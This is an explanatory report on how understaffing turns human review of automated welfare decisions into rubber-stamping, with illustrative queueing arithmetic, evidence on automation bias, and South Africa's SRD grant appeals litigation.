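# Staffing the oversight of government AI in low-capacity states

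## What reviewing and auditing government AI involves, and what low capacity means

Governments use software to help decide who receives welfare payments and which claims to investigate. Many laws allow this if a person keeps some control over the result. Somebody then has to check the software's output, and somebody else has to find out whether the checking works. Many public offices have few people for either job, and staff can end up approving results with a signature or a mouse click without looking at the case.

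### The path of one claim

The UN's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (Philip Alston, 2019) divides the welfare uses of digital technology into identity checks, eligibility, calculation and payment, fraud detection, risk scoring, and communication with recipients. If a mother of two applies for a monthly child grant, her claim could pass through all of them.

The applicant fills in a form at a counter, and a clerk types it up. The clerk needs to know the scheme's rules and speak her language, because a misspelt name or wrong birth date will cause a failed match later. Software then checks her details against a national register. In India that register is Aadhaar, a database of fingerprints, iris scans and photographs that covered more than 1.2 billion people by 2019. If the match fails, an official has to confirm her identity another way, which requires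 access to other records and permission to accept them.

Next the software compares the mother's details with payroll, tax and death records, and outputs "approve", "refuse" or "flag for attention". A few technical staff maintain the matching rules, and they need a colleague from the grant programme who can tell them whether a rule reflects the law. Say the payroll register still lists a job that the mother lost in March, so the software outputs "refuse".

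A careful office sends that refusal to an official before it takes effect. The official opens the file, sees that the refusal rests on one payroll entry, looks at its date and telephones the former employer. To do this, the official needs knowledge of the scheme, some idea of how the databases go wrong, evidence other than the software's own output, and the authority to reverse the refusal. This is an example of *front-line review*, in which an official checks an individual decision or recommendation made by a system, before or after it takes effect.

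The review can fail in more than one way. An official who approves the output without an examination that could have changed the result is *rubber-stamping*. If the official reads the file but trusts the payroll entry over the dismissal letter the mother attached, the likely cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to scrutinize a machine's output less than the evidence warrants. Either way, the mother suffers an *exclusion error*, the refusal or removal of a person who was entitled to a benefit.

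She can appeal, which is also front-line review but happens after the decision has taken effect. The appeal needs an official who did not handle the first review and who knows enough law to give written reasons. She must also have received a notice stating the ground of refusal, and she quite often needs a relative or a paralegal to help her answer it. If she never appeals, the error may go unnoticed. Even if she wins, her payment may stop again, because many schemes repeat the database comparison every few months and can override an official's manual correction.

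Audit comes after front-line review, if it happens at all. *Second-line audit* is a check of the system and its front-line reviewers by people who do not run the system. These auditors may work for the ministry's internal audit unit, a regulator, or the *national audit office*, the public body that audits a government's spending and performance (formally, a supreme audit institution). Internal auditors use similar terms differently. In their "three lines" model, the managers who run a process are the first line, risk and compliance staff are the second, and internal audit is the third, while external auditors are outside the three lines. Here, "second-line audit" covers any check from outside the operation, including both internal and external audits.

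The auditors mainly look for a pattern behind the mother's refusal. They draw a sample of refusals, work out how many were wrong, and ask whether the payroll register is out of date for everyone or only for her. They also check how well the reviewers catch errors. The *override rate*, the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes, is easy to compute from the system's logs but hard to interpret, because a rate of 1% could come from an excellent system or from reviewers who approve everything without checking. The *detection rate*, the share of wrong outputs sent to a reviewer that the reviewer catches, is much more informative, but an auditor can calculate it only by knowing which outputs were wrong. Auditors can solve this with a *seeded error*, a case with a known wrong output that they place among real cases. They can also use a *back-check*, an independent repeat of a sample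 of reviews or audits, to test whether the originals were done properly. This work requires people who can query a database, draw a sample and read benefit law, and audit offices tend to have very few of them.

### Which systems count as AI

The software in the mother's case only compared lists. Public debate groups such systems with far more complex ones. *AI for social protection*, a commentary from the American research institute Brookings, describes Australia's Robodebt as AI-based, although it matched social security payments against tax office income data and calculated overpayments from the difference. Robodebt wrongly sent debt notices to more than 500,000 people. The same commentary covers a pilot in Togo that used machine learning to identify the households most in need from mobile phone metadata and satellite images. Language models, which can summarise a file or draft a letter,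 are a later addition.

The reviewer's task changes along this range. With a database match, the official usually has to check whether one record is out of date. A machine-learning score may combine so many factors that the official has no single entry to verify. A language model's summary of the mother's letter might leave out the dismissal, so the official has to read the original anyway. All three kinds of system need people to check them. Simple systems are easier to check, but governments also tend to run them on millions of people, so the total amount of checking can be larger.

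### Low capacity as a mismatch

A *low-capacity state* is a state, or an office within one, with too few trained staff, records or funds to carry out the duties its rules assign. Capacity is therefore relative to workload. Fifty reviewers may be enough for a thousand cases a month but far too few for a hundred thousand, and a new duty can push an office into low capacity even if no one leaves. Rich countries can have this problem too. In 2026 New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development began annual checks on about 330,000 benefit clients and wrongly suspended payments to some 14,450 people because of a processing backlog. In *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026), the Public Service Association, a union, blamed the backlog on the loss of more than 700 jobs. In *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026), the ministry blamed its own underestimate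 of the work.

Reviews can fail for lack of skills or records as well as lack of people, and hiring does not solve those other problems. Brookings warns against presuming that welfare officials who process claims can easily become managers of AI systems. An office that doubles its untrained clerks may get twice as many sign-offs but little improvement in review. Alston gives figures of 502 million people in sub-Saharan Africa and 357 million in South Asia without official identification, and in Liberia birth registration stood at 5 per cent. A reviewer there who doubts a failed identity match may have no document to check it against.

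Reviewers can lack authority even where skill and records are good. The official who spots the stale payroll entry may be unable to reverse the refusal on the screen, or may need a signature from a superior in the district capital. Even a fully staffed team can be short of time if the law allows it two days per batch or if its members also run the front counter. The usual measure is *time per case*, the total reviewer minutes available divided by the number of cases to be reviewed, and in some systems it is only seconds.

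An office could have all of these things and still approve everything, because managers reward speed or because each reversal costs money. So finding that nobody really examines the cases is not, by itself, good evidence that the office needs more staff.

### What oversight policies ask for, and Green's objections

Most of the legal requirements concern front-line review. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms and sorts them by the kind of oversight they prescribe. Twenty-three are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten concern American risk-assessment tools for criminal justice and child protection.

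Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best-known model is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. South Africa and Kenya have similar default prohibitions, while Brazil and Uganda permit fully automated decisions but give protections to the people affected. A common protection is the right to human review of the decision afterwards. Another fourteen documents emphasise human discretion. Canada's directive, for instance, reserves the final decision in high-impact federal cases for a human. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the word precisely, but Green finds three common ideas: the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information without relying on the output.

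One objection to policies that require human oversight of government algorithms is that the evidence does not support them. A ban on "solely" automated decisions is easy to escape because even nominal human involvement satisfies the letter of the law. A right to review after the fact leaves the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to exercise that right. Giving officials discretion to override an algorithm often makes things worse. American judges, for example, regularly overrode recommendations to release defendants, and detention rates rose. Studies also found that explaining a recommendation can lead people to trust it more even when it is wrong.

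The second objection is that the policies let an agency adopt a bad algorithm with a clear conscience, because a human oversees it and the agency can blame that human when it fails. Green's example is a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and insisted that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although the department's leadership had chosen a system known to have low accuracy on Black faces.

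Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the justification.

Much of the evidence comes from experiments and from American courts and police forces, where reviewers at least had the power to disagree, so it is unclear how much of it applies to a short-staffed office. It shows that adding reviewers doesn't guarantee better decisions, but staffing may still matter. Green cites an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-protection staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. His alternative, institutional oversight, also needs people to run the tests and write the justification, and someone independent who can read it critically. In a state with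 very few such specialists, it would move much of the shortage from the front line to the second line.

### The rules of 2025 and 2026

The most detailed current law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires the agency using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It lets the deployer decide how to organise its own resources for this, but requires it to keep the system's logs for at least six months. The logs help auditors, though six months may well be shorter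 than the gap between audits.

One provision in *Article 14 Human Oversight* does contain a number, requiring at least two competent people to separately confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The provision sets a minimum number of people per decision but doesn't limit how many decisions they can confirm in a day.

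None of these duties yet applies to benefit systems. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for this group of high-risk systems. Until then, officials in member states such as Poland work mainly under the GDPR's older restriction on solely automated decisions.

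New Zealand, by contrast, removed humans from more first decisions in 2026. A law passed in May lets the benefits ministry approve an automated system to "make any decision" under specified provisions, "with appropriate safeguards" (quoted in the Otago Daily Times, *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'*, 2026). The Ministry of Social Development's *Updating automated decision making use in MSD processes* defines an automated decision as one with no substantial human involvement, and says the ministry will use such decisions where the rules leave no room for discretion. Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, says in *Modernising our processes* that clients will be told when software made a decision about them and that a person will always carry out any review. This is the after-the-fact review that Green criticised. It needs far fewer reviewers than checking every case,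 but it covers only the people who ask for a review.

Neither the EU articles nor New Zealand's published safeguards set a staffing level, either as a ratio of reviewers to cases or as a minimum time per case, which leaves open how a regulator would tell good oversight from bad. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. The simpler kind of check is already familiar in business. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from a privacy professionals' association, describes company teams who point to an organisational chart and assume that it satisfies Article 26. A public agency might do the same. On the wording alone, one trained official with the right authority might be enough for any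 number of cases, unless a court or regulator decides that "necessary support" includes the time to read them.

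## How a shortage of reviewer time turns review into approval

An office that has to review every output of a system has a roughly fixed number of reviewer minutes each month, but the number of outputs depends on how many people apply and how often the software runs. A shortage of reviewer time is fairly likely, because agencies often adopt the software when they are short of people. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, describe American child-welfare agencies with heavy workloads and high staff turnover that turned to algorithms to "do more with less". Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, report similar pressure on British public services, as do Ho, Martin and colleagues, in *Evaluation as Due Process*, on understaffed American state agencies that administer benefits. The software can also add work. In the agency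 where Saxena and Guha spent two years, caseworkers who were already short of time collected data for the algorithms and repaired the disruption the algorithms caused.

### Four ways to deal with a backlog

An illustrative office receives 20,000 cases a month and has ten reviewers with 120 usable hours each. If a proper examination takes 15 minutes, the team's 1,200 hours are enough for 4,800 examinations, and the other 15,200 cases join the backlog every month. After a year the backlog is 182,400 cases, and the last person in it will wait more than three years.

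In queueing theory, utilisation is the work that arrives in a period divided by the work the team can do in that period. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies queueing theory to teams that check AI output. In its model, waits grow without limit once utilisation reaches 1, and in the office above it is over 4. Waits get long well before that point because cases arrive irregularly and reviewers can't save unused time from quiet days for busy ones. Other things equal, the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is utilisation. That factor is 4 at a utilisation of 0.8, 9 at 0.9 and 19 at 0.95. A team with barely enough capacity for its average workload will therefore already have long waits.

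The office can respond by hiring. It would need 42 reviewers to give every case its 15 minutes, and the 32 new salaries would appear in the budget.

It can let people wait. Applicants then complain, their lawyers cite statutory deadlines, and the monthly figures contain a backlog that keeps going up.

The office can also send fewer cases to review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where mistakes have very serious consequences, does this by capping reviewers' total hours. But the office then has to say openly that 15,200 cases a month get no review, and a law that promises review to everyone may forbid leaving them out.

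Finally, it can shorten each review to the 3.6 minutes available. A monthly return will then show 20,000 cases received, 20,000 reviewed and none pending. The average processing time will look excellent, but the detection rate, which the return doesn't show, will fall. Hiring 32 more reviewers would produce the same three numbers, but shortening the reviews adds nothing to the budget. Nobody even has to decide to shorten them, because once a manager sets a clearance target, the reviewers work out for themselves how long they can spend on a file. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a risk framework for AI agents, describes a similar decline, in which repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until review becomes reflexive. It adds that this decline can go unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through.

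Reviewers who approve outputs without examining them under these conditions may be behaving sensibly. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each output, estimates the chance that it is wrong, and examines it only if that chance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is θ/(κK), where θ is the value of a unit of reviewer time, κ is the reviewer's skill at finding errors, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. Time spent on one file delays everyone behind it, so θ rises with congestion, and so does the threshold. In one of their numerical examples, the threshold rises from about 11% to about 33% as risky-looking outputs become more common and the queue gets more congested. The reviewer then approves an output without examining it even if she thinks it has a one-in-four chance of being wrong. The model doesn't assume any cognitive bias. Its result is mathematical rather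 than an observation of real reviewers, but it suggests that training people to be more vigilant won't do much about an overloaded queue.

The result depends heavily on whose losses count in K. A mother who is wrongly refused a child grant loses that money, but the office may lose nothing. If the office counts only its own losses, K can be so small that the threshold exceeds 100%, and the best policy in the model is to check nothing.

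In the model, some of the errors that reviewers miss come back to the team as extra work. In one simulation, doing a task by hand takes an hour on average and reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of the drafts return later for lengthy correction. An AI-assisted task then takes an average of 51 minutes of human time, so the saving is 9 minutes rather than 30. A software company will notice the extra work because its broken code comes back to the same engineers. In a benefits office, an error comes back only if the claimant appeals, and the appeal may go to a tribunal with a different budget. Short reviews therefore appear to save the most time where claimants are least able to appeal.

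### How to spend 3.6 minutes a case

An office with 3.6 minutes per case can look briefly at every case or carefully at a few. Which works better depends on how quickly reviewers find errors. Suppose a reviewer who examines a file for t minutes catches a share 1 − exp(−t/12) of the errors, where the 12 is an invented number for illustration. Each further minute then catches the same fraction of the remaining errors, so the first minutes catch the most, and 12 minutes catches about 63%. Bartolucci and Vivo use the same curve, with an additional term for errors that no amount of review would find.

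If reviewers have no other demands on their time, reviewing all 20,000 cases for 3.6 minutes each catches about 26% of the errors. Spending the same total time on a random quarter of the cases, at 14.4 minutes each, catches about 70% of the errors in that quarter but only 17% of the total. Reviewing every case briefly catches more errors because the early minutes of each review are the most productive.

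But before checking a file, a reviewer has to log in, wait for the record to load, find the right attachment and work out what the case is about. If this takes 3 minutes, a 3.6-minute review leaves 36 seconds for checking. The table shows how this affects the share of all errors caught.

| Cases reviewed | Minutes per reviewed case | Errors caught if opening a file takes no time | Errors caught if it takes 3 minutes |
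| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3.6 | 26% | 5% |
| Half | 7.2 | 23% | 15% |
| A third | 10.8 | 20% | 16% |
| A quarter | 14.4 | 17% | 15% |
| A tenth | 36 | 10% | 9% |

The ranking has reversed, and reviewing a sample now finds more errors than reviewing everything. If one output in ten is wrong, there are 2,000 errors a month. An office finds about 100 of them if it reviews every output, and about 300 if the same staff review a random quarter. The two policies find equally many errors when opening a file takes roughly a minute and a half. The time it takes to open a file therefore largely decides whether an office should spread its effort or concentrate it, and an office could measure that time with a stopwatch. Concentration also has limits, because after half an hour on one file there is little left to find, as the bottom row shows.

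When each file takes 3 minutes to open, doubling the team to 20 reviewers raises detection under full review sixfold, from 5% to about 30%, because all of the added time goes into checking. Losing two reviewers cuts detection to zero, because the remaining eight have only 2.9 minutes a case, too little to open the file, although they could still sign off 20,000 cases a month. Better software might be cheaper than hiring, since cutting the opening time from 3 minutes to 1 would raise detection from 5% to about 19%, as much as nearly six extra reviewers would.

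The example leaves out errors that can't be detected from the file. If a third of the errors are of this kind, say because the faulty payroll register is the only record, every figure in the table drops by a third, and more review time doesn't help find them. Detection may also start slowly in practice, because a reviewer can't notice a contradiction between two documents until they have read both. This would have the same effect as a longer start-up time for each file, and would favour spending longer on fewer files. However, reviewing a random quarter of files gives three-quarters of the wrongly refused applicants no chance of correction before the refusal takes effect, while a brief look at every file gives each of them a small chance. An office might reasonably accept finding fewer errors overall for that reason, though a 5% chance offers little protection.

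### What experiments show about hurried reviewers

The arithmetic assumes that people use their few minutes as well as they can. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for the AI's weak points or checked borderline cases, which seems sensible. Some concentrated on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which seems a poorer use of the time. The workshops were about designing interfaces and had only a dozen participants, so they are weak evidence on error rates. They do suggest that people left to themselves will often try to check everything, even when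 they have far too little time.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled test of time pressure, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate in view. In each round, they had limited time for half of the images. The AI's estimates improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of the AI-assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate.

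Limited time made the errors from these reversals larger, though the reversals were no more frequent. The experts also gave more weight to the AI's estimate when they were hurried. More experienced participants relied on it less. Rosbach and colleagues note that some earlier studies found that time pressure increased reliance on automation, while others found that it reduced it.

The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was good, so the rate among wrong outputs must be higher. It also counts only cases where an expert abandoned a correct judgement already made alone, but a benefits official usually sees the software's answer first and may never form her own view. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of clinical decision support in which erroneous advice raised the likelihood of an incorrect judgement by 26%.

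Such results may overstate automation bias among people doing their normal jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend, and people paid by the task have good reason to hurry. All four studies that found no bias used domain experts on tasks from their own field. Where studies with experts on realistic tasks did find bias, it was much weaker. The survey attributes much of the measured bias to participants who have no incentive to review properly. This is reassuring about well-motivated professionals, but an official with a quota and 3.6 minutes a case has reason to hurry, as the crowd workers did.

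Evidence from public services also points both ways. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they were. He also cites findings that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify. But two experiments on the assessment of schoolteachers found no automation bias when a prediction contradicted other evidence, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. In the second experiment, however, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Reviewers of welfare decisions could likewise approve the refusals that fit their prejudices and question the others, and the office's average rates would not show it.

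Officials who take an algorithm seriously may still use it in unexpected ways. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment in public employment agencies that gave caseworkers predictions of how long each job seeker would remain unemployed. The researchers hoped to shift effort towards people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers updated their beliefs and changed how they spent their effort, but not in the way the researchers intended.

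Replacing the invented 12 in the example would require an experiment that gave benefit officials different amounts of time per case and counted the wrong decisions they caught. None of these experiments did that. They support the weaker claim that time pressure can make people rely more on a system's answer, though it doesn't always. The backlog argument doesn't depend on that claim, because even an unbiased reviewer can't find a contradiction in a document she had no time to open.

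### The price of disagreeing

Besides time, skill and authority, a reviewer needs the motivation to do the job properly, which Faas and colleagues count among the conditions of effective oversight. Office rules can weaken that motivation because they often make it much easier to agree with the software than to disagree.

Agreeing with the software usually takes one click. To override it, a reviewer may have to write reasons, attach evidence and wait for a superior. If this takes 20 minutes in the illustrative office, each override uses up the time for five or six other cases, and a reviewer with a monthly quota has to make up that time elsewhere. Even if the reviewers already knew which 2,000 outputs were wrong, correcting them all would take about 670 hours, more than half of the team's time, not counting the time needed to examine files. The reviewers might well stop looking for errors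 that they don't have time to correct.

Fear of blame also pushes officials to accept the software's decisions. If an official overrides a refusal and the applicant turns out to be ineligible, the official's name is on the payment. If she lets a wrong refusal stand, the applicant may never appeal and the mistake may never surface. Green describes the risk that staff will be blamed for a bad algorithm. That risk could in principle make them more careful, and there is some evidence that people who must answer for their decisions show less automation bias. But it only helps if wrong approvals of the software's output come to light about as often as wrong overrides do.

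The best field evidence on these questions comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and much of it is encouraging. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report's risk from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or more, the tool marked the investigation as "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without one. The county later found that a technical fault had been feeding the tool wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real records, which made some of the displayed scores too high or too low.

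De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. In data covering 11,802 reports, they recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what workers saw and did. The workers clearly paid attention to the tool, since their decisions followed the scores more closely after it was introduced, but they didn't follow it blindly. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were also well founded, since more than half of the investigated cases with an underestimated score in that range led the agency to provide services to the family, compared with 15% of the others.

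Results were more modest where workers needed a supervisor's approval to disagree with the tool. Workers investigated 66% of all the cases marked "mandatory", and 57% of those that the tool had marked by mistake. They were therefore more likely to reject a mistaken flag than a flag in general, but they still went along with most of the mistaken ones. (Some families with a mistaken flag may have needed a visit for other reasons, so not all of these investigations were errors.) *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) later used regressions to confirm that workers overrode the tool appropriately in most cases, but it found a slight automation bias where closing the case required the supervisor's approval. This comes close to directly measuring the effect of a signature requirement, though the county didn't assign the requirement at random and the flagged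 cases differed from others in their scores.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results to the conditions of the work. The staff heard the original call and had access to the underlying records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not, and they had time to inspect them. They had also learned to make such decisions before the tool existed. An office with minutes per case and a faulty register as its only source lacks most of these conditions. New recruits who have never worked without the software may also lack the experience, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether they would do as well as the study's staff.

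### What a low override rate can mean

Managers who don't know the detection rate tend to look at the override rate instead. If reviewers override 1% of outputs and 10% are wrong, they have caught at most a tenth of the errors, and fewer if some of their overrides reversed correct decisions. With the same override rate, if only 1% of outputs are wrong, they may have caught every error. Dividing the override rate by the error rate gives an upper limit on the detection rate, but the system's log records only the override rate. Polish job centre clerks changed their system's result in fewer than one case in a hundred, and that figure alone is consistent with either excellent review or none at all.

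In the illustrative office, the software is wrong in one case in ten. Reviewers spend 3.6 minutes on each case, 3 of them opening the file, and catch 5% of the errors. Even if they correct every error they catch, the log will show an override rate of about 0.5%. The rate will be the same in an office where the software is wrong in only one case in 200 and reviewers catch and correct every error.

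Regulators and managers can interpret the override rate in opposite ways. Green notes that official guidance, including that of the UK Information Commissioner's Office, treats decisions as solely automated if humans agree with the algorithm too often. A very low rate would then suggest rubber-stamping. But if a rule demands more overrides, reviewers can satisfy it by reversing correct decisions. Green adds that if policymakers trust an algorithm so little that they want frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

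A manager with a budget to cut may see that ten reviewers changed only 0.5% of 20,000 decisions and take this as proof that the software is 99.5% accurate. If the manager then lets two reviewers go, the remaining eight no longer have time to open every file. If they still sign off all 20,000 cases with a click, the override rate drops to almost nothing. The next year's figures will then make the software look even more accurate and the remaining reviewers even less necessary. This sequence is an inference from the arithmetic, not a documented history of any one agency. To interrupt it, the manager would need an independent estimate of the software's error rate, from re-examined samples or seeded errors, which also takes staff time to produce.

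## South Africa: automated grant checks and the appeals against them

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant pays R370 a month to adults aged 18 to 59 who have little or no income. The government introduced it in May 2020, during the pandemic, and has kept extending it. Software decides each application, and a refused applicant can appeal to an independent tribunal. In a long-running court case, counsel for two groups challenging the rules said that the tribunal receives a million appeals a month and refuses 99% of them. The tribunal might produce figures like these because it has far too few people, or because its rules stop it from looking at anything new, however many people it has.

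### How the agency decides

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) accepts SRD applications only electronically. The High Court judge Leonard Twala (2025) described the process in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The applicant declares that she has insufficient means and answers screening questions, including how much money she received in the last month. SASSA checks her details against government databases, including tax records, the unemployment insurance fund and the student aid scheme. It also asks her bank how much money came into her account that month. If the deposits exceed R624, she doesn't get the grant. If the database and bank results conflict, the bank's result prevails.

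These checks are simple comparisons without machine learning, and SASSA repeats them every month. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* put the number of people on the system in August 2026 at about 15 million and the number paid at about 8.5 million. When the government set the R624 threshold in 2022, it was in line with the official food poverty line. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, gives the current line as R855, so a person can be too poor to buy enough food and still have too much money to qualify for the grant.

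A refused applicant has 90 days to appeal, on the same kind of electronic platform. Under regulation 6(b), the minister must appoint as many tribunal members "as may be necessary". Regulation 6(c) bars the appellant from submitting any evidence or information that she didn't give SASSA when she applied. Since the online form lets her upload only what it asks for, the tribunal has little more to go on than her original answers and the results of the checks.

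Suppose a man's cousin deposits R700 in his account for their grandmother's medicine, and he hands the money over the same day. The bank reports the R700 and SASSA refuses him the grant. A pharmacy receipt and a note from the grandmother would explain the deposit, but he can't send either to the tribunal. Even with a whole afternoon for his case, a tribunal member would be working from the same R700 figure that the software used.

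### What the High Court found and what the applicants alleged

The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaigning organisation #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations, and Twala ruled largely in their favour on 23 January 2025. His judgment recounts both sides' submissions at length before giving his own findings, and readers can easily confuse the submissions with the findings.

| Claim | Standing in the judgment |
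| --- | --- |
| The government's databases are out of date | Both sides accepted this, and Twala found that the errors keep many entitled people from the grant |
| The bank check treats any deposit as income | Twala found this, and noted that SASSA's own reports had called the check a blunt instrument |
| The appeal shuts out new evidence | The regulation does so in plain words, and the state conceded the point |
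| Between 10% and 15% of approved applicants go unpaid each month | Neither side disputed this |
| The checks serve to keep numbers down and save money | Twala found this; the state had denied it |
| The department openly admitted that it designed the barriers to stay within budget | The applicants submitted this, and Twala did not adopt it as a finding |
| About 35% of eligible claimants are wrongly refused | The applicants submitted this, and Twala made no finding on the rate |

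The 35% figure comes from an October 2021 report by the Southern Africa Labour and Development Research Unit (SALDRU). The judgment's footnote credits the report jointly to a team at the National Treasury, which is now one of the parties defending the system. Its reasoning was that SASSA's employment data were one to two years old and South Africans often move in and out of work, so many people recorded as employed had since lost their jobs. On that basis, the report suggested that SASSA was refusing 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants.

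The 35% is a share of eligible people, not of refusals. The share of refusals that were wrong would have been much higher, and the report suggested that it might have been almost all of them. But the report inferred the 35% from the age of the data and job turnover, without re-examining refused applications. The figure also predates the April 2022 regulations, which changed the income threshold and gave the bank check priority. It gives reason to suspect a large error rate but is a poor guide to the current one.

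The state conceded that the appeal process doesn't allow further evidence. The judgment records that the process is therefore too narrow and would need to become a complete rehearing on the merits. The Treasury then defended the rest of the system by arguing that this wider appeal would correct any wrongful exclusion by the bank check and any conflict between the bank and the databases. No such appeal existed at the time. Twala doubted that it would be enough, because the delay between an application and the end of an appeal would be too long for the people concerned.

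Twala's orders struck out the database and bank checks and defined income as money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. They also required SASSA to accept applications at its offices, although the state had argued that people in rural areas could borrow a smartphone, from their chief if necessary. They deleted the word "not" from regulation 6(c), so that an appellant may submit new evidence. They gave the government four months to produce plans for paying approved applicants and for raising the grant and the threshold. The applicants lost their challenge to the screening questions, which Twala thought legitimate. None of the orders sets a number of tribunal members or a minimum time for an appeal.

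### The hearing of August 2026

The state appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Gilbert Marcus, for the Treasury, argued that the country couldn't afford a more generous grant. He put the extra cost at a minimum of R93 billion a year and a maximum of R139 billion, according to GroundUp, or R109 billion, according to Roberts. Almost all of this is the cost of larger payments to more people, so the estimate is very little help in working out the cost of reviewers.

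Herman van Eeden, for SASSA and the Department of Social Development, argued that with 15 million people on the system, a process that required human intervention would lead to "administrative paralysis", and that the state's human resources could never match the online system. He acknowledged that outdated records could exclude people wrongly. He said such a person would learn the reason for the refusal, correct the record with the body that held it, and appeal. The tribunal would then check the information from the databases. So in the state's own account, the appeal is largely a second check of the databases. Twala had already called it absurd to make applicants responsible for keeping the government's databases up to date.

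Jason Brickhill, for the applicants, replied that the order for in-person help wouldn't require SASSA to abandon its online system. It would apply only to the minority of new applicants who can't apply online. The judges also seemed interested in this group, and one of them, Pieter Meyer, asked why SASSA's offices couldn't help people who can't afford a cellphone. Van Eeden pointed to self-service kiosks at the offices, but Brickhill said these were only a pilot at some of them. Brickhill also said that there were a million appeals a month and that 99% were refused, which he called "a massive red flag".

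As a friend of the court, the Global Center on AI Governance argued that an automated decision about survival support must come with individual reasons that the person affected can understand. An appeal is little help to somebody who doesn't know which record or deposit counted against her.

The court reserved judgment and had still not ruled when Damons (2026) reported on the case on 25 November in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. The delay is holding up the permanent policy meant to replace the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028 in the meantime.

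### Whether human review is affordable

Van Eeden and Brickhill were talking about very different amounts of work. The table assumes that each possible task takes 15 minutes a case and that each reviewer works 160 hours a month. The last column uses an illustrative cost of R500,000 a year per reviewer, including office and equipment. The figure for new applications comes from GroundUp's *SASSA gets about 80,000 new SRD grant applications each month*.

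| What people would examine | Cases a month | Hours a month | Full-time reviewers | Cost a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone on the system | 15 million | 3,750,000 | 23,400 | R11.7 billion |
| Everyone on the system who isn't paid | 6.5 million | 1,625,000 | 10,200 | R5.1 billion |
| Every appeal | 1 million | 250,000 | 1,600 | R0.8 billion |
| Every new application | 80,000 | 20,000 | 125 | R0.06 billion |

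"Paralysis" is a fair description of the top row. SAnews' *Social grants remain central as Social Development tables R302bn budget* puts the SRD grant's 2026 allocation at R36.4 billion, so checking everybody by hand every month would cost about a third as much as the grant. But the applicants hadn't asked for that. 500 staff could serve every new applicant even if they all came to an office and each needed an hour instead of 15 minutes, and Brickhill expected only a minority to come.

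Real appeals fall in between, and neither side fully addresses them. About 1,600 reviewers would cost roughly 2% of what the government spends on the grant. (The number needed rises to about 2,100 if each reviewer has only 120 usable hours a month, as assumed earlier for the illustrative office.) That is a lot of people to hire and train, but paying them would not be fiscally impossible.

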